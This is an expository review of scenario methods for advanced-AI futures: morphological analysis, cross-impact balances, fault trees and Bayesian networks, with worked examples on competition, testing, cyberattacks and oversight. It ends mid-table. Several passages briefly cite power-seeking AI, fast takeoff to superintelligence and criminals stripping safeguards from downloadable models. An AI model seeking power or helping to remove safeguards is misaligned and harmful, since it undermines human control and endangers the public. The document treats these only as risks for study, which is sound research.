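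- One developer at least a year ahead of all others, a US lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement. It thought these three could not all be true at present.

Only the first and last of these are claims about what could happen. Excluding harmless downloadable models is an editorial choice, and a reader who took the final set as the full range of plausible futures would wrongly conclude that open release always ends badly. If applied literally, the third exclusion also has the odd effect of removing every world without faster research unless somebody there has solved the problem of AI's goals. It would have helped here to add a state such as "not relevant", which is Ritchey's remedy when none of a factor's existing states fit.

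These four exclusions reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The Centre narrowed these to about ten by grouping similar combinations and asking whether the differences within each group would change the lesson for policy. Most of the narrowing therefore depended on judgement about what readers needed. Twenty outside experts then reviewed the drafts, and their comments led to further changes. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense stand-off more likely, so the scenario now includes both endings.

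*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five finished stories. In "The Plateau", progress slows as developers run out of good training data. In "Big AI", a few American companies come to dominate. "Diplomacy" centres on a serious AI incident that slows development, "Arms Race" on rivalry between states, and "Take-off" on AI that improves itself. To help readers compare them, Özcan and colleagues plot all five by the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. The Centre had chosen morphological analysis to get beyond two-axis frameworks, but nine factors are evidently too many for readers to keep in mind.

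The two organisations also disagree about what is plausible. GO-Science's "Open Frontier" scenario comes close to the first combination the Centre excluded. In it, AI progress slows and AI research is not fully automated, yet the world splits into American and Chinese spheres of influence and state cyberattacks raise tensions. Morphological analysis cannot settle which team is right, but it shows exactly where they differ, which would be hard to find by comparing two finished stories.

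### A survey with 15 million combinations

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies a variation of the method on a much larger scale. It uses 14 factors, including how quickly AI advances, who develops it first and how countries compete. The paper gives the number of states as 47, but its results table lists 46. The reported total of 15,116,544 combinations also matches 46 states, with four factors having four states each and ten having three.

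A small group usually does the checking in a morphological analysis. Kilian and colleagues thought this unsuitable for a subject on which experts disagree widely, so they ran a survey. They sought responses from AI companies, universities, risk researchers, defence analysts and members of online forums on AI safety. Respondents rated how likely each state was and how much it would affect society and security. The survey drew 79 responses on likelihood but 42 on impact, perhaps because the impact questions called for more speculation.

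Among single states, a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or less, had the highest impact score, 0.88, but a likelihood of only 0.45. AI systems that seek power or influence scored high on both, with 0.84 for impact and 0.65 for likelihood. Respondents with only basic knowledge gave much more scattered answers than the experts.

Kilian and colleagues then scored each pair of states by averaging the two states' ratings. They report having 1,120 pairs left after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. But 46 states in 14 factors can form only 981 pairs across different factors. The appendix also defines three forms of superintelligence, and treating these as a fifteenth factor raises the maximum to 1,119, one fewer than they report. The filter therefore seems to have removed no real contradictions. Their only example of an inconsistent pair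 is a state matched with itself.

Finally, they used an algorithm called k-means, which sorts items into groups with similar values. The user decides how many groups there will be, and they settled on four. Each group became a future:

- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inward, AI stays fairly weak, and advanced systems arrive only after about 2062.
- **Accelerating Change:** large technology companies gain power over governments, and AI changes society faster than institutions can manage.
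- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** advanced abilities emerge from many simple AI systems communicating with one another.
- **Emergence:** a non-Western country achieves a fast takeoff before 2042, during an arms race. This is the least likely of the four and has the greatest impact.

Sorting by score can group largely unrelated states. In Accelerating Change, monopolies grow and blocs of nations compete for dominance, yet safety standards and governance do fairly well. Kilian and colleagues welcome such unusual combinations, and this one may be worth considering, but it arose because the states had similar scores, without anyone judging that they belong together.

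### Do the pair scores measure interaction?

Kilian and colleagues wanted to show how the factors depend on one another, but their pair scores cannot show this because respondents were told to rate each state independently. Each pair score is the average of two separate ratings, so it is the same whether the two states encourage each other or rule each other out.

One of their own examples makes the problem clear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI about as capable as humans in all domains, has a likelihood of 0.51. A "competitive takeoff", in which governments and companies race towards rapid advances that they can see coming, has 0.55. The average is 0.53. If these numbers were probabilities, the chance of both would have to lie within certain limits:

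max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Here, the probability that AGI and a competitive takeoff both happen must be between 0.06 and 0.51. It cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one, so 0.53 is too high however strongly the two are linked. If they were independent, it would be about 0.28.

Kilian and colleagues write that their project does not aim to predict any particular path, and that they presented the survey to respondents as an exercise in ranking, not prediction. On that reading, 0.53 measures plausibility and the upper limit does not apply. The data partly support this. The likelihoods for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in over 40 years are 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43. These add up to 1.51, though at most one of the three can come true, so respondents can't have been giving ordinary probabilities.

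But a plausibility ranking should at least put sensible pairs above impossible ones, and this one does not. "Low capability" means that AI improves only marginally on the systems of 2022, so it is incompatible with a fast takeoff, which by definition ends in superintelligence. Yet that pair averages 0.36, while low capability with a slow takeoff, which makes sense, averages 0.30. The impossible pair ranks higher only because respondents thought a fast takeoff more likely than a slow one.

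The study also reports correlations between ratings, which come closer to measuring interaction. For example, ratings for fast takeoff have a strong negative correlation with ratings for a wait of more than 40 years for advanced AI. That suggests respondents held fairly coherent views, but it doesn't show how one development would affect another. Pessimistic people might rate both an arms race and weak governance as likely without believing that either leads to the other.

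The survey would have had to ask about pairs to measure interaction properly, but there are 981 pairs, and few people would have finished a survey that long. A workshop could make that many judgements, and Ritchey's advice to set aside pairs of factors with no direct connection would shorten the work considerably.

### What checking pairs leaves out

Even a careful check of every pair misses conflicts that arise only when three states combine. The Centre for Future Generations' last exclusion is an example. It rules out scenarios in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone, the US leads China by less than a year, and there is no treaty. Any two of these conditions can hold together. If a treaty has created an international consortium, that consortium can be a year ahead of everyone while the US lead over China is under a year. Without a treaty, one American company can be a year ahead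 of everyone, or the US and China can be nearly level. A table of pairs therefore has no cell for this conflict, and the Centre found it only because it also checked triplets.

The four-factor example has the opposite fault. The analyst ruled out intense competition with thorough testing because rivals would have no time to test. With strong oversight, however, a regulator could force every developer to test thoroughly despite the competition. She should have excluded the combination of intense competition, thorough testing and weak oversight. Replacing her first exclusion with this one leaves 10 configurations instead of 8. In the two extra configurations, regulation works despite intense competition, and a government would presumably want to know about these most.

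Checking every triplet is rarely practical. The Centre's nine factors have 144 pairs of states but 672 triplets, more than the 512 full combinations, so reading the whole list of combinations would be quicker. Analysts can instead check triplets only where a judgement about a pair seems to depend on a third factor.

The method also captures little about how strongly one factor influences another. Ritchey lets analysts mark a pair as possible but unlikely, but each configuration is ultimately either kept or excluded. Thorough testing probably makes cyberattacks less common without preventing them, so the analyst has to allow thorough testing both with and without cyberattacks. The proportions among the remaining configurations are also not probabilities. Six of the eight configurations in the table have moderate competition because the exclusions removed more configurations with intense competition,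 not because moderate competition is 75% likely.

The check also doesn't record the direction of influence. The pair "intense competition, thorough testing" gets the same cross whether competition causes developers to skip tests or one developer's skipped tests cause rivals to speed up. A regulator needs to know which it is, because limits on competition might help in the first case and compulsory testing in the second.

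Configurations also have no order in time. One with common attacks and strong oversight could describe a world where attacks led the government to act, or one where oversight came first and failed to prevent them. The Centre for Future Generations added this order after filtering, by writing its scenarios period by period. The two versions of "The Plateau" are identical until mid-2027, when a leading company finishes a very large training run. In one, the new model disappoints, investment dries up, and people gradually find good uses for cheaper AI. In the other, the model succeeds and a rival releases a comparable one for anyone to download. Outsiders remove its safeguards within months, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks.

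## Cross-impact analysis: scoring how factors influence one another

In cross-impact analysis, experts judge how strongly one development influences another, whereas checking pairs of states only shows which ones can exist together. In the probabilistic family of methods, experts estimate how likely each event is and how that estimate would change if another event happened. In the other family, called cross-impact balances, they score each influence on a scale from strongly hindering to strongly promoting, without using probabilities.

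### Events that change each other's chances

Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (2024), trace probabilistic cross-impact methods to "Future", a card game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the 1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card named an event and its probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed. Many later methods in effect have a computer play this game repeatedly. Rare combinations of events occur in only a few runs, so these methods estimate their probabilities poorly, even though some of those combinations may do the most damage.

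Asking experts for conditional probabilities has its own difficulty, which is that the answers easily contradict one another. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that AI-aided cyberattacks become common next year (A) and a 60% chance that developers cut testing short (B). She adds that if developers do cut testing short, attacks have a 70% chance of becoming common. Her last two answers imply a 42% chance that both happen (70% of 60%), which is more than the 30% she gave for common attacks alone. The upper limit on the chance of two events together also limits the conditional probability:

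P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) / P(B)

Here it is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so she can't say 0.7 without changing one of her other answers. Each of the three answers sounds reasonable by itself, and with ten events she would have to keep 45 pairs consistent.

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (2022), ask instead how many times likelier one event becomes if the other occurs:

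multiplier = P(A given B) / P(A)

A multiplier of 1 means the events are independent. Roponen and Salo, who use the same definition, cite evidence that people judge relative sizes better than absolute ones. The multiplier is also the same whichever event comes first in the question, so each pair of events needs only one question instead of two. However, it does not show which event causes the other, or whether either does.

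Multipliers can still conflict. Suppose the overall chance of an attack is 30%, and attacks are 1.5 times as likely when developers cut testing short. The chance in that case is 45%, so it must be only 7.5% when testing is thorough to keep the overall chance at 30%. An expert who finds 7.5% implausibly low should lower the multiplier. Salo and colleagues recommend working out, before each new question, the range of answers that would fit the earlier ones, because it is hard to tell which answers are wrong once a long list of them conflicts.

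### Putting limits on a risk

Salo and colleagues focused on safety-critical systems, such as nuclear facilities, where overestimating a risk is acceptable but underestimating it should be avoided. Experts can answer with ranges, and a computer then searches all the probabilities that fit those ranges for the highest and lowest possible risk.

In the two-event example, suppose harm occurs only if both testing is cut short and attacks are common. Given only the 30% and 60% probabilities, the chance of both events could be anywhere between 0 and 30%. If the expert adds that the multiplier lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the range narrows to between 14.4% and 21.6%.

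A fuller test used a nuclear waste repository in Dessel, Belgium, with nine factors and 1,152 configurations. The risk was the chance that people would receive a radiation dose above a safety threshold.

| Information used | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| Ranges for the probability of each state | 57.6% |
| The same, plus multipliers for factors with a known link | 57.1% |
| The same, plus near-independence among six factors | 42.7% |

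The figures are illustrative and are not evidence about the real site's safety. Most of the improvement came from ruling out unknown links, by limiting the multipliers among six factors to between 0.995 and 1.005, while describing the known links barely helped. A similar improvement would be hard to get for AI, because an assessor could probably describe several links between competition, testing and oversight, but would struggle to show that any two of them are almost exactly independent.

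Roponen and Salo's method calculates a probability for every configuration even when some of the experts' estimates are inconsistent. They used it to study what 3D printing could mean for the Finnish Defence Forces. They also answer several objections to attaching probabilities to the future. One is that nobody can list every outcome in advance, and they reply that analysts can add a factor or split an outcome later without discarding earlier answers. They concede that better calculation cannot fix other problems, including changing conditions and the experts' subjectivity, and they leave those to careful interviewing.

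### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balances in 2001 to avoid practical difficulties with the older methods. Experts judge whether a given state of one factor would promote or restrict a given state of another. They usually score the influence from −3 (strongly restricting) to +3 (strongly promoting), with 0 for no influence, and enter the scores in a table called a cross-impact matrix. Each score has a direction, unlike a multiplier, so competition can affect oversight more than oversight affects competition. Experts score only direct influences, and the indirect ones are calculated from those scores.

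To test a configuration, the analyst takes each factor in turn and adds up the scores that its possible states receive from the current states of all the other factors:

impact on state l of factor j = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the current state of factor i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for its influence on state l of factor j. The configuration is consistent if every factor is already in the state with the highest total, or ties for it:

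Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every factor j and every state l

In other words, the rest of the world does not push any factor towards a different state more strongly than towards its present one.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people, Tom, Nancy, Ray, Helen and Max, who may each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Tom tends to follow Helen, while Ray likes to take the opposite side to Max. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. In one, everyone is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement and the rest disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly.

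An analyst can also start from an inconsistent configuration, move every factor to its highest-scoring state, recalculate the totals, and repeat. If Tom starts out indifferent, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree, the group reaches the second consistent combination after five rounds. Some systems never settle and instead cycle through the same configurations.

### The four-factor example with scores

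The invented example of competition, testing, cyberattacks and oversight needs six scores if every other influence is zero.

| Influence | Score | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competition on testing | 2 | Developers in a race skip tests |
| Oversight on testing | 1 | A weak regulator lets them |
| Testing on attacks | 2 | Criminals get models with dangerous abilities that testers missed |
| Oversight on competition | 1 | Nobody restrains the race |
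| Competition on oversight | 2 | Governments hesitate to slow their own companies |
| Attacks on oversight | −1 | Victims demand regulation |

The scores refer to each factor's first-named state, which is the bad one: intense competition, testing cut short, common attacks and weak oversight. A positive score means that the source's first state promotes the target's first state and hinders its second by the same amount. The source's second state has the opposite effects. Intense competition therefore adds 2 to "cut short" and subtracts 2 from "thorough", and moderate competition does the reverse.

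In the world where everything is bad, the totals are:

| Factor | Current state | Scores received | Total | Total for the other state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | intense | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Testing | cut short | 2 + 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Attacks | common | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Oversight | weak | 2 − 1 | 1 | −1 |

This configuration is consistent because every factor is in its highest-scoring state. The all-good configuration, in which every factor is reversed, is also consistent, but the other 14 are not. Only oversight influences competition, so a consistent configuration must pair intense competition with weak oversight, or moderate competition with strong oversight. Those two factors then determine the state of testing, which determines the state of attacks.

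The scores link attacks to the other factors, which the morphological filter does not do. They also support a much bolder claim, that no mixture of good and bad would last.

Now suppose another expert thinks that a wave of attacks would do far more to force a government's hand, and changes the last score from −1 to −3. In the all-bad world, the total for weak oversight becomes 2 − 3 = −1, so oversight moves to strong. The all-good world fails for the opposite reason, because rare attacks now weaken oversight more than moderate competition supports it. No consistent configuration remains. If the analyst starts from the all-bad world and updates all four factors at once, she gets a cycle:

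| Step | Competition | Testing | Attacks | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | intense | cut short | common | weak |
| 1 | intense | cut short | common | strong |
| 2 | moderate | cut short | common | strong |
| 3 | moderate | thorough | common | strong |
| 4 | moderate | thorough | rare | strong |
| 5 | moderate | thorough | rare | weak |
| 6 | intense | thorough | rare | weak |
| 7 | intense | cut short | rare | weak |

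An eighth update returns to the starting point. Together, the updates form a recognisable story in which attacks lead to regulation, the regulation works, and people forget why they wanted it. A list of possible configurations could not have produced this sequence.

A single judgement therefore determines whether this world gets stuck in one of two conditions or swings between them indefinitely. At a score of −2, the totals for oversight tie, and both extreme worlds only just count as consistent. All three scores seem defensible, and it's hard to think of data that would settle which is right.

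Averaging the two experts' scores would hide their disagreement, so it seems better to run each expert's matrix separately. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020) make a similar recommendation for experts with conflicting worldviews in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, which collects researchers' experiences with the method from 13 reports. They warn that a group's "consensus" score may be a majority vote or reflect who has the most influence in the room, and that the calculation can then give the result what one of their sources calls "an air of rigour".

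### Influences that do not add up

The method assumes that influences add, which is often untrue. Suppose two of the factors are a regulator's legal powers and its technical staff. The powers achieve little unless the regulator also has staff who can judge whether a developer's tests were any good, and the staff can only write reports if the regulator has no powers. Yet the method requires a fixed score for each factor's influence on testing, whatever the state of the other. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues report from practice that it is difficult to score one factor's influence on another when it depends on a third, and that handling this takes considerable experience.

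One fix is to merge the two factors into one with the states "both", "only one" and "neither". That works if the analyst notices the problem, but there may be many such cases. A typical study has only 10 to 20 factors because the scoring takes so long. Fifteen factors with three states each need 1,890 scores.

Experts may also not intend a score of 2 to cancel two scores of −1 exactly. The inequality partly addresses this because it only compares totals. Doubling every score leaves the result unchanged, so experts do not have to agree on what one point means. They still have to agree on relative strengths, and the difference between −1 and −3 was a disagreement about those.

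### When consistency excludes too much

Salo and colleagues object that the consistency rule is too strict. In one of Weimer-Jehle's own earlier examples, only 3 of 324 configurations passed, and Salo and colleagues constructed matrices where none did. They consider this dangerous in risk assessment, since total risk is a sum over every configuration:

P(harm) = Σ P(harm given configuration) × P(configuration)

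Suppose the all-bad world has a 30% probability and a 10% chance of severe harm, and the all-good world has a 40% probability and a 1% chance. The 14 mixed worlds share the remaining 30%, with an 8% chance of severe harm. The total chance of severe harm is 5.8%, but an analyst who counted only the two consistent worlds would get 3.4%.

The criticism is right about estimating risk, but cross-impact balances are not really suited to that use because they produce no probabilities. Salo and colleagues accept that analysts can deliberately add risky configurations back in, but object that no theory shows whether the analysts have added enough. They also suggest that a matrix without any consistent configuration may reflect inconsistent judgements, but it need not. The scores behind the eight-step cycle are coherent and describe a system that does not settle, which a government would want to know.

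Excluding configurations can also narrow a discussion. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues report that experts sometimes lose a future worth discussing this way. They suggest letting people describe the future they want, then using the matrix to find what stands in its way. For example, a government might want a future with intense competition, thorough testing, rare attacks and strong oversight. With the original scores, three of these four factors are out of balance, oversight most of all. Intense competition adds 2 to the score for weak oversight, and rare attacks add 1. The government would therefore need to protect its regulator from industry pressure, and from complacency once attacks became rare.

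However, Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite a few comparisons in which the method found futures that groups had missed when they built scenarios by discussion alone. Even with a strict filter, the method can find more scenarios because it checks every configuration, while a group of experts may think of only five.

### Steps without dates

The eight-step cycle could take eight months or forty years, because nothing in the matrix fixes the length of a step. The order of events also depends partly on the rule for updating. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules:

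- Move every inconsistent factor to its best state at once.
- Move each of them only one state towards its best.
- Move only the factor that is furthest out of balance.
- Rank the factors from fastest to slowest and move the first inconsistent one.

All four updating rules give the same consistent configurations, but they can give different cycles. With the score of −3, the eight configurations missing from the table form a second cycle if every factor moves at once. If only the factor furthest out of balance moves, all eight lead into the first cycle, so the second cycle exists only because of the updating rule.

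The rule matters even more after a shock. Under the original scores, a spectacular attack in the all-bad world might push the government into strong oversight overnight. Competition and oversight would then be equally out of balance. If oversight lapses first, everything returns to the all-bad world. If competition eases first, testing becomes thorough, attacks become rare, and the world ends up all good. If both change at once, the world alternates between two configurations indefinitely. The outcome depends on whether companies or politicians react faster. The six scores don't include that information, but the fourth rule at least requires the analyst to state her assumption about it.

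Several researchers have tried to add real dates. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, describes an earlier version called dynamic cross-impact balances, in which experts fill in a new matrix when a factor crosses a threshold. This produces a tree of possible histories, but nobody knows in advance how many matrices it will need. Zhao proposes a simpler procedure in which experts fill in one matrix for each period at the outset. The analyst then picks the consistent configuration with the greatest weight in each period and links these configurations into a chain. A configuration's weight is the number of starting configurations that lead to it.

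Zhao calls the resulting chain the most probable path, but weight isn't a probability because it counts every starting point equally, including ones that nobody expects. Zhao also points out that in a symmetrical matrix, the best and worst configurations have equal weight, so the chain could jump from one extreme to the other between periods. The four-factor matrix has this problem, since four starting points lead to each extreme if all factors move at once. Zhao suggests breaking such ties with extra weights or a vote among experts. The procedure also ignores cycles, so if a later period had the score of −3, the chain would have no entry for that period.

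### Shocks and uncertain scores

A standard matrix has no place for sudden events or for doubt about the scores themselves. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, published in April, adds both. The worked example is an energy transition with 15 factors of three states each, in five-year steps from 2025 to 2050. The matrix comes from Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, who had a language model play the panel of experts. Ross ran the model 500 times in each of several set-ups:

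- **One large shock:** random disturbances to the scores are 4.5 times their normal strength in 2030.
- **Different worlds:** the analyst replaces the matrix with one for a smoother or a more strained transition and keeps it throughout.
- **Uncertain scores:** the computer draws every score at random around the experts' figure, with a wider spread in later periods.
- **Ordinary shocks:** random disturbances act on a fixed matrix, as a baseline for comparison.

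The analysis is meant to show why outcomes differ, whereas an ordinary forecast shows only one band of uncertainty. In most set-ups, none or almost none of the runs ended with high emissions in 2050, but 2.8% of the runs with uncertain scores (14 of 500) did. An analyst who relied only on the central matrix would have missed that outcome.

Ross makes clear that the 2.8% is not a probability. The figure depends heavily on how fast uncertainty in the scores grows. In this set-up, the spread of each score is six times as wide in 2050 as in 2025, while in Ross and Ross it grows to only 1.5 times its initial width. Ross did not run a full sensitivity analysis, so the effect of a smaller increase is unknown.

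In the single-shock runs, an average of 43% of periods ended in an inconsistent configuration. This figure may overstate how fragile the transition is, because some of the instability results from stopping early. Ross allowed at most seven updates per period because, with more, most periods would have ended in the same favourable outcome. The comparison between worlds changes both the matrix and the strength of the shocks, so it cannot show which of the two made the difference.

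Ross describes such work as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and not as a model of how a real system adjusts. Random draws can show what happens if the experts misjudged an influence they had listed, but they can't identify a factor the experts left out, and Ross leaves that problem to other methods. Ross and Ross add that the approach looks for stable configurations and does not explicitly model a break in which the system starts to work differently. The most worrying AI scenarios involve such breaks, for instance if AI takes over most AI research.

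Even so, drawing scores at random improves the analysis with little effort. In the four-factor example, an analyst who thought −1, −2 and −3 equally likely could report that the two extreme worlds are stable in two-thirds of cases and that no world is stable in the rest. Reporting this is more honest than choosing one score and presenting the result as a finding.

### Few applications to advanced AI

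Hardly anyone seems to have published a cross-impact matrix for the risks of advanced AI. Koessler and Schuett reviewed the probabilistic version of the method among other techniques. As an example, they suggest splitting "advances in AI" into events such as advances in hardware and in algorithms, then asking experts to forecast each event alone and again assuming another has happened. They also call the technique very complex, which may help explain why so few examples exist.

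The closest application concerns global crises in general. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become entangled. The model has ten factors, each with three to five possible states. For global governance, the states are minimal engagement, rival blocs, multilateral cooperation, and "thick" global governance. Software tests every configuration to find those whose states support one another. The Cascade Institute illustrates the calculation with arbitrary scores, so the example's results are not findings about the world.

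Researchers have collected plenty of expert opinion about AI, but mostly on individual risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts could each choose three of 24 risks as their main concerns for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. This ranking helps researchers decide which risks to put in a matrix, but it doesn't cover the 552 possible influences of one risk on another.

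A smaller matrix would be feasible. The six factors in the UK Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios have only 30 possible influences between them. A workshop could score these in a day or two, and the office could then check whether its five scenarios are internally consistent. Justifying the scores would be harder. Experts on energy can look back at how earlier price rises affected investment, but nobody has yet seen how governments respond to a long run of serious AI-aided attacks.

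## Event chains and Bayesian networks: estimating the probability of harm

A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model needs a rough estimate of how likely serious harm is, which filtered lists of configurations and cross-impact balances don't provide. The fault trees and event trees that nuclear engineers use can give this estimate for fairly simple chains of events. Bayesian networks can also represent a condition that affects several events at once, which matters a great deal for AI.

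### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with the harm and works backwards, asking what would have to happen for it to occur. She joins the causes with gates. Behind an AND gate, every cause must occur. Behind an OR gate, one is enough. If the causes are independent, the probabilities are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose the harm is a hospital losing its patient records for weeks after an AI-aided attack. Four things must happen in the same year: criminals obtain a capable model, they use it to break into the hospital's network (30%), the staff do not notice in time (40%), and the backups fail (25%). The criminals can obtain the model by stealing it (10%) or by getting round the safeguards on a public one (20%), so the OR gate gives a 28% chance that they obtain it. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.84%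 a year for the whole tree.

The tree also helps the analyst compare remedies. Preventing theft altogether would lower the risk to 0.6%, but halving the failure rate of the backups would lower it to 0.42%. Engineers use the term "minimal cut sets" for the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the harm. This tree has two, one for each way of obtaining the model, and both include failed backups.

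An event tree runs forwards from a first event and also covers the milder outcomes. This one starts with the break-in and uses the same probabilities.

| What happens after the break-in | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice in time | 60% | £0.1 million |
| Staff miss it, but the backups work | 30% | £1 million |
| Staff miss it and the backups fail | 10% | £10 million |

The average loss per break-in is £1.36 million, and almost three-quarters of that comes from the least likely outcome.

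Researchers were applying these methods to AI by 2017, when Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI used a simpler structure, with six premises joined by a single AND gate. The first was that building the relevant kind of system would be feasible by 2070, and the last was that humanity's loss of power would count as an existential catastrophe. He gave the premises probabilities from 40% to 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He estimated each probability assuming the earlier premises were true. Multiplying estimates made without that assumption can give a badly wrong result.

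### Why dependence matters

Suppose an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). Now suppose the attacker has either a capable model, which makes every step 90% likely, or a weak one, which makes every step 10% likely, with even odds of each. Every step still has a 50% chance overall, but the whole attack now succeeds 29.5% of the time:

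½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

An analyst who asked only about single steps would get the same five answers in both cases and could underestimate the danger nearly tenfold.

With an OR gate, dependence instead lowers the probability of harm. If the five steps were alternative routes to the same harm, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 96.9% if they were independent, but 70.5% if success depended on which model the attacker had. The second figure is lower because an attacker with a weak model is likely to fail on every route.

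Carlsmith's precaution of assuming at each step that all the earlier ones have succeeded solves the problem in principle. An expert who follows it should give 50% for the first step, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% for the last two, because each success is further evidence that the attacker has the capable model. Those numbers multiply to 29.5%. In practice, people can easily forget to revise their opinion of the attacker at each step.

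In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because a model that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at others. Touzet and colleagues also say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence. Defences can be linked in the same way. In the hospital example, a shortage of money might cause both understaffed security and untested backups, in which case the 0.84% estimate is too low.

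### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by one-way arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method, and doctors, insurers and others now use versions of it.

The invented example of competition, testing, cyberattacks and oversight makes a small network. Arrows run from competition and oversight to testing, and from testing to attacks. Suppose competition is equally likely to be intense or moderate, and oversight equally likely to be weak or strong. The table for testing might then be:

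| Competition | Oversight | Chance that developers cut testing short |
|---|---|---|
| intense | weak | 90% |
| intense | strong | 30% |
| moderate | weak | 40% |
| moderate | strong | 10% |

If attacks have a 70% chance of becoming common when testing is cut short and a 20% chance when it is thorough, their overall chance is 41%. Unlike cross-impact scores, the entries in this table do not have to combine by a fixed rule. For example, weak oversight raises the chance of shortened testing by 60 percentage points when competition is intense and by 30 points when it is moderate.

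Analysts can also reason backwards from evidence. If attacks become common, the chance that developers had cut testing short rises from 42.5% to 72%, and the chance that oversight is weak rises from 50% to 64%. Pearl later added rules for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions, which can differ from what analysts would infer from observing the same facts. For example, observing that developers test thoroughly suggests that the regulator is probably strong, but a developer's decision to test thoroughly does not strengthen the regulator.

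A Bayesian network for the five-step attack would have one variable for the model's capability, with an arrow to each step. The analyst could then report a 29.5% chance of success before anyone knows how capable the model is, and 59% once tests show that it is capable.

A Bayesian network can require many probability estimates. A variable with n yes-or-no causes needs 2ⁿ of them, so ten causes require 1,024. One shortcut is the "noisy OR", in which the analyst estimates only how likely each cause is to produce the effect by itself. This reduces the 1,024 estimates to ten, but it brings back the assumption that the causes act independently.

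### From test scores to annual damage

The research organisation SaferAI has made the most developed attempt to quantify AI risk in this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

The team classified attacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in the methodology paper's example. With advice from cybersecurity experts, they chose nine pathways as scenarios, ranging from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured kinds of attack that have been common in the past, and included only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

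**Building the models.** For each scenario, they estimated annual damage as a product of four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of a successful attack was broken into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. AND and OR gates join the steps, with a CHOICE gate for cases where an attacker has several options but can try only one.

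The team then estimated the baseline, meaning the damage without AI. For ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, they assumed 10 groups making 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. This gives roughly $102 million in damage a year. As a check, they calculated that their assumptions implied about $600 million in ransom payments worldwide, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. To test whether their reviewers were paying attention, they also falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

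To connect these factors to AI, the team looked for benchmarks with realistic tasks that they could rank by difficulty and that current models could not yet complete. As indicators, they chose Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

**Estimating uplift.** Uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker's results. Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Doing this for the small-company ransomware scenario took nine cybersecurity experts eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five invented experts.

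Finally, the team combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many rounds, a computer drew a random value for every factor from one expert's ranges and calculated the damage. Using a single expert per round kept a pessimist's high estimates together.

The team handled dependence between the steps of an attack partly by asking experts to assume that the previous step had succeeded. This is equivalent to assuming that all the earlier steps had succeeded only if an attacker cannot reach one step without completing those before it. Otherwise, it can give too low a probability, as in the five-step example, where it gives 22.6% instead of 29.5%. The benchmark score also accounts for some of the dependence, because it acts as a common cause of success at several steps, like the capability variable in the five-step network. However, it cannot account for differences between attackers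 who use the same AI.

### What the cyber models found

The table shows the simulated experts' results for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each cell gives the most likely value, followed by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
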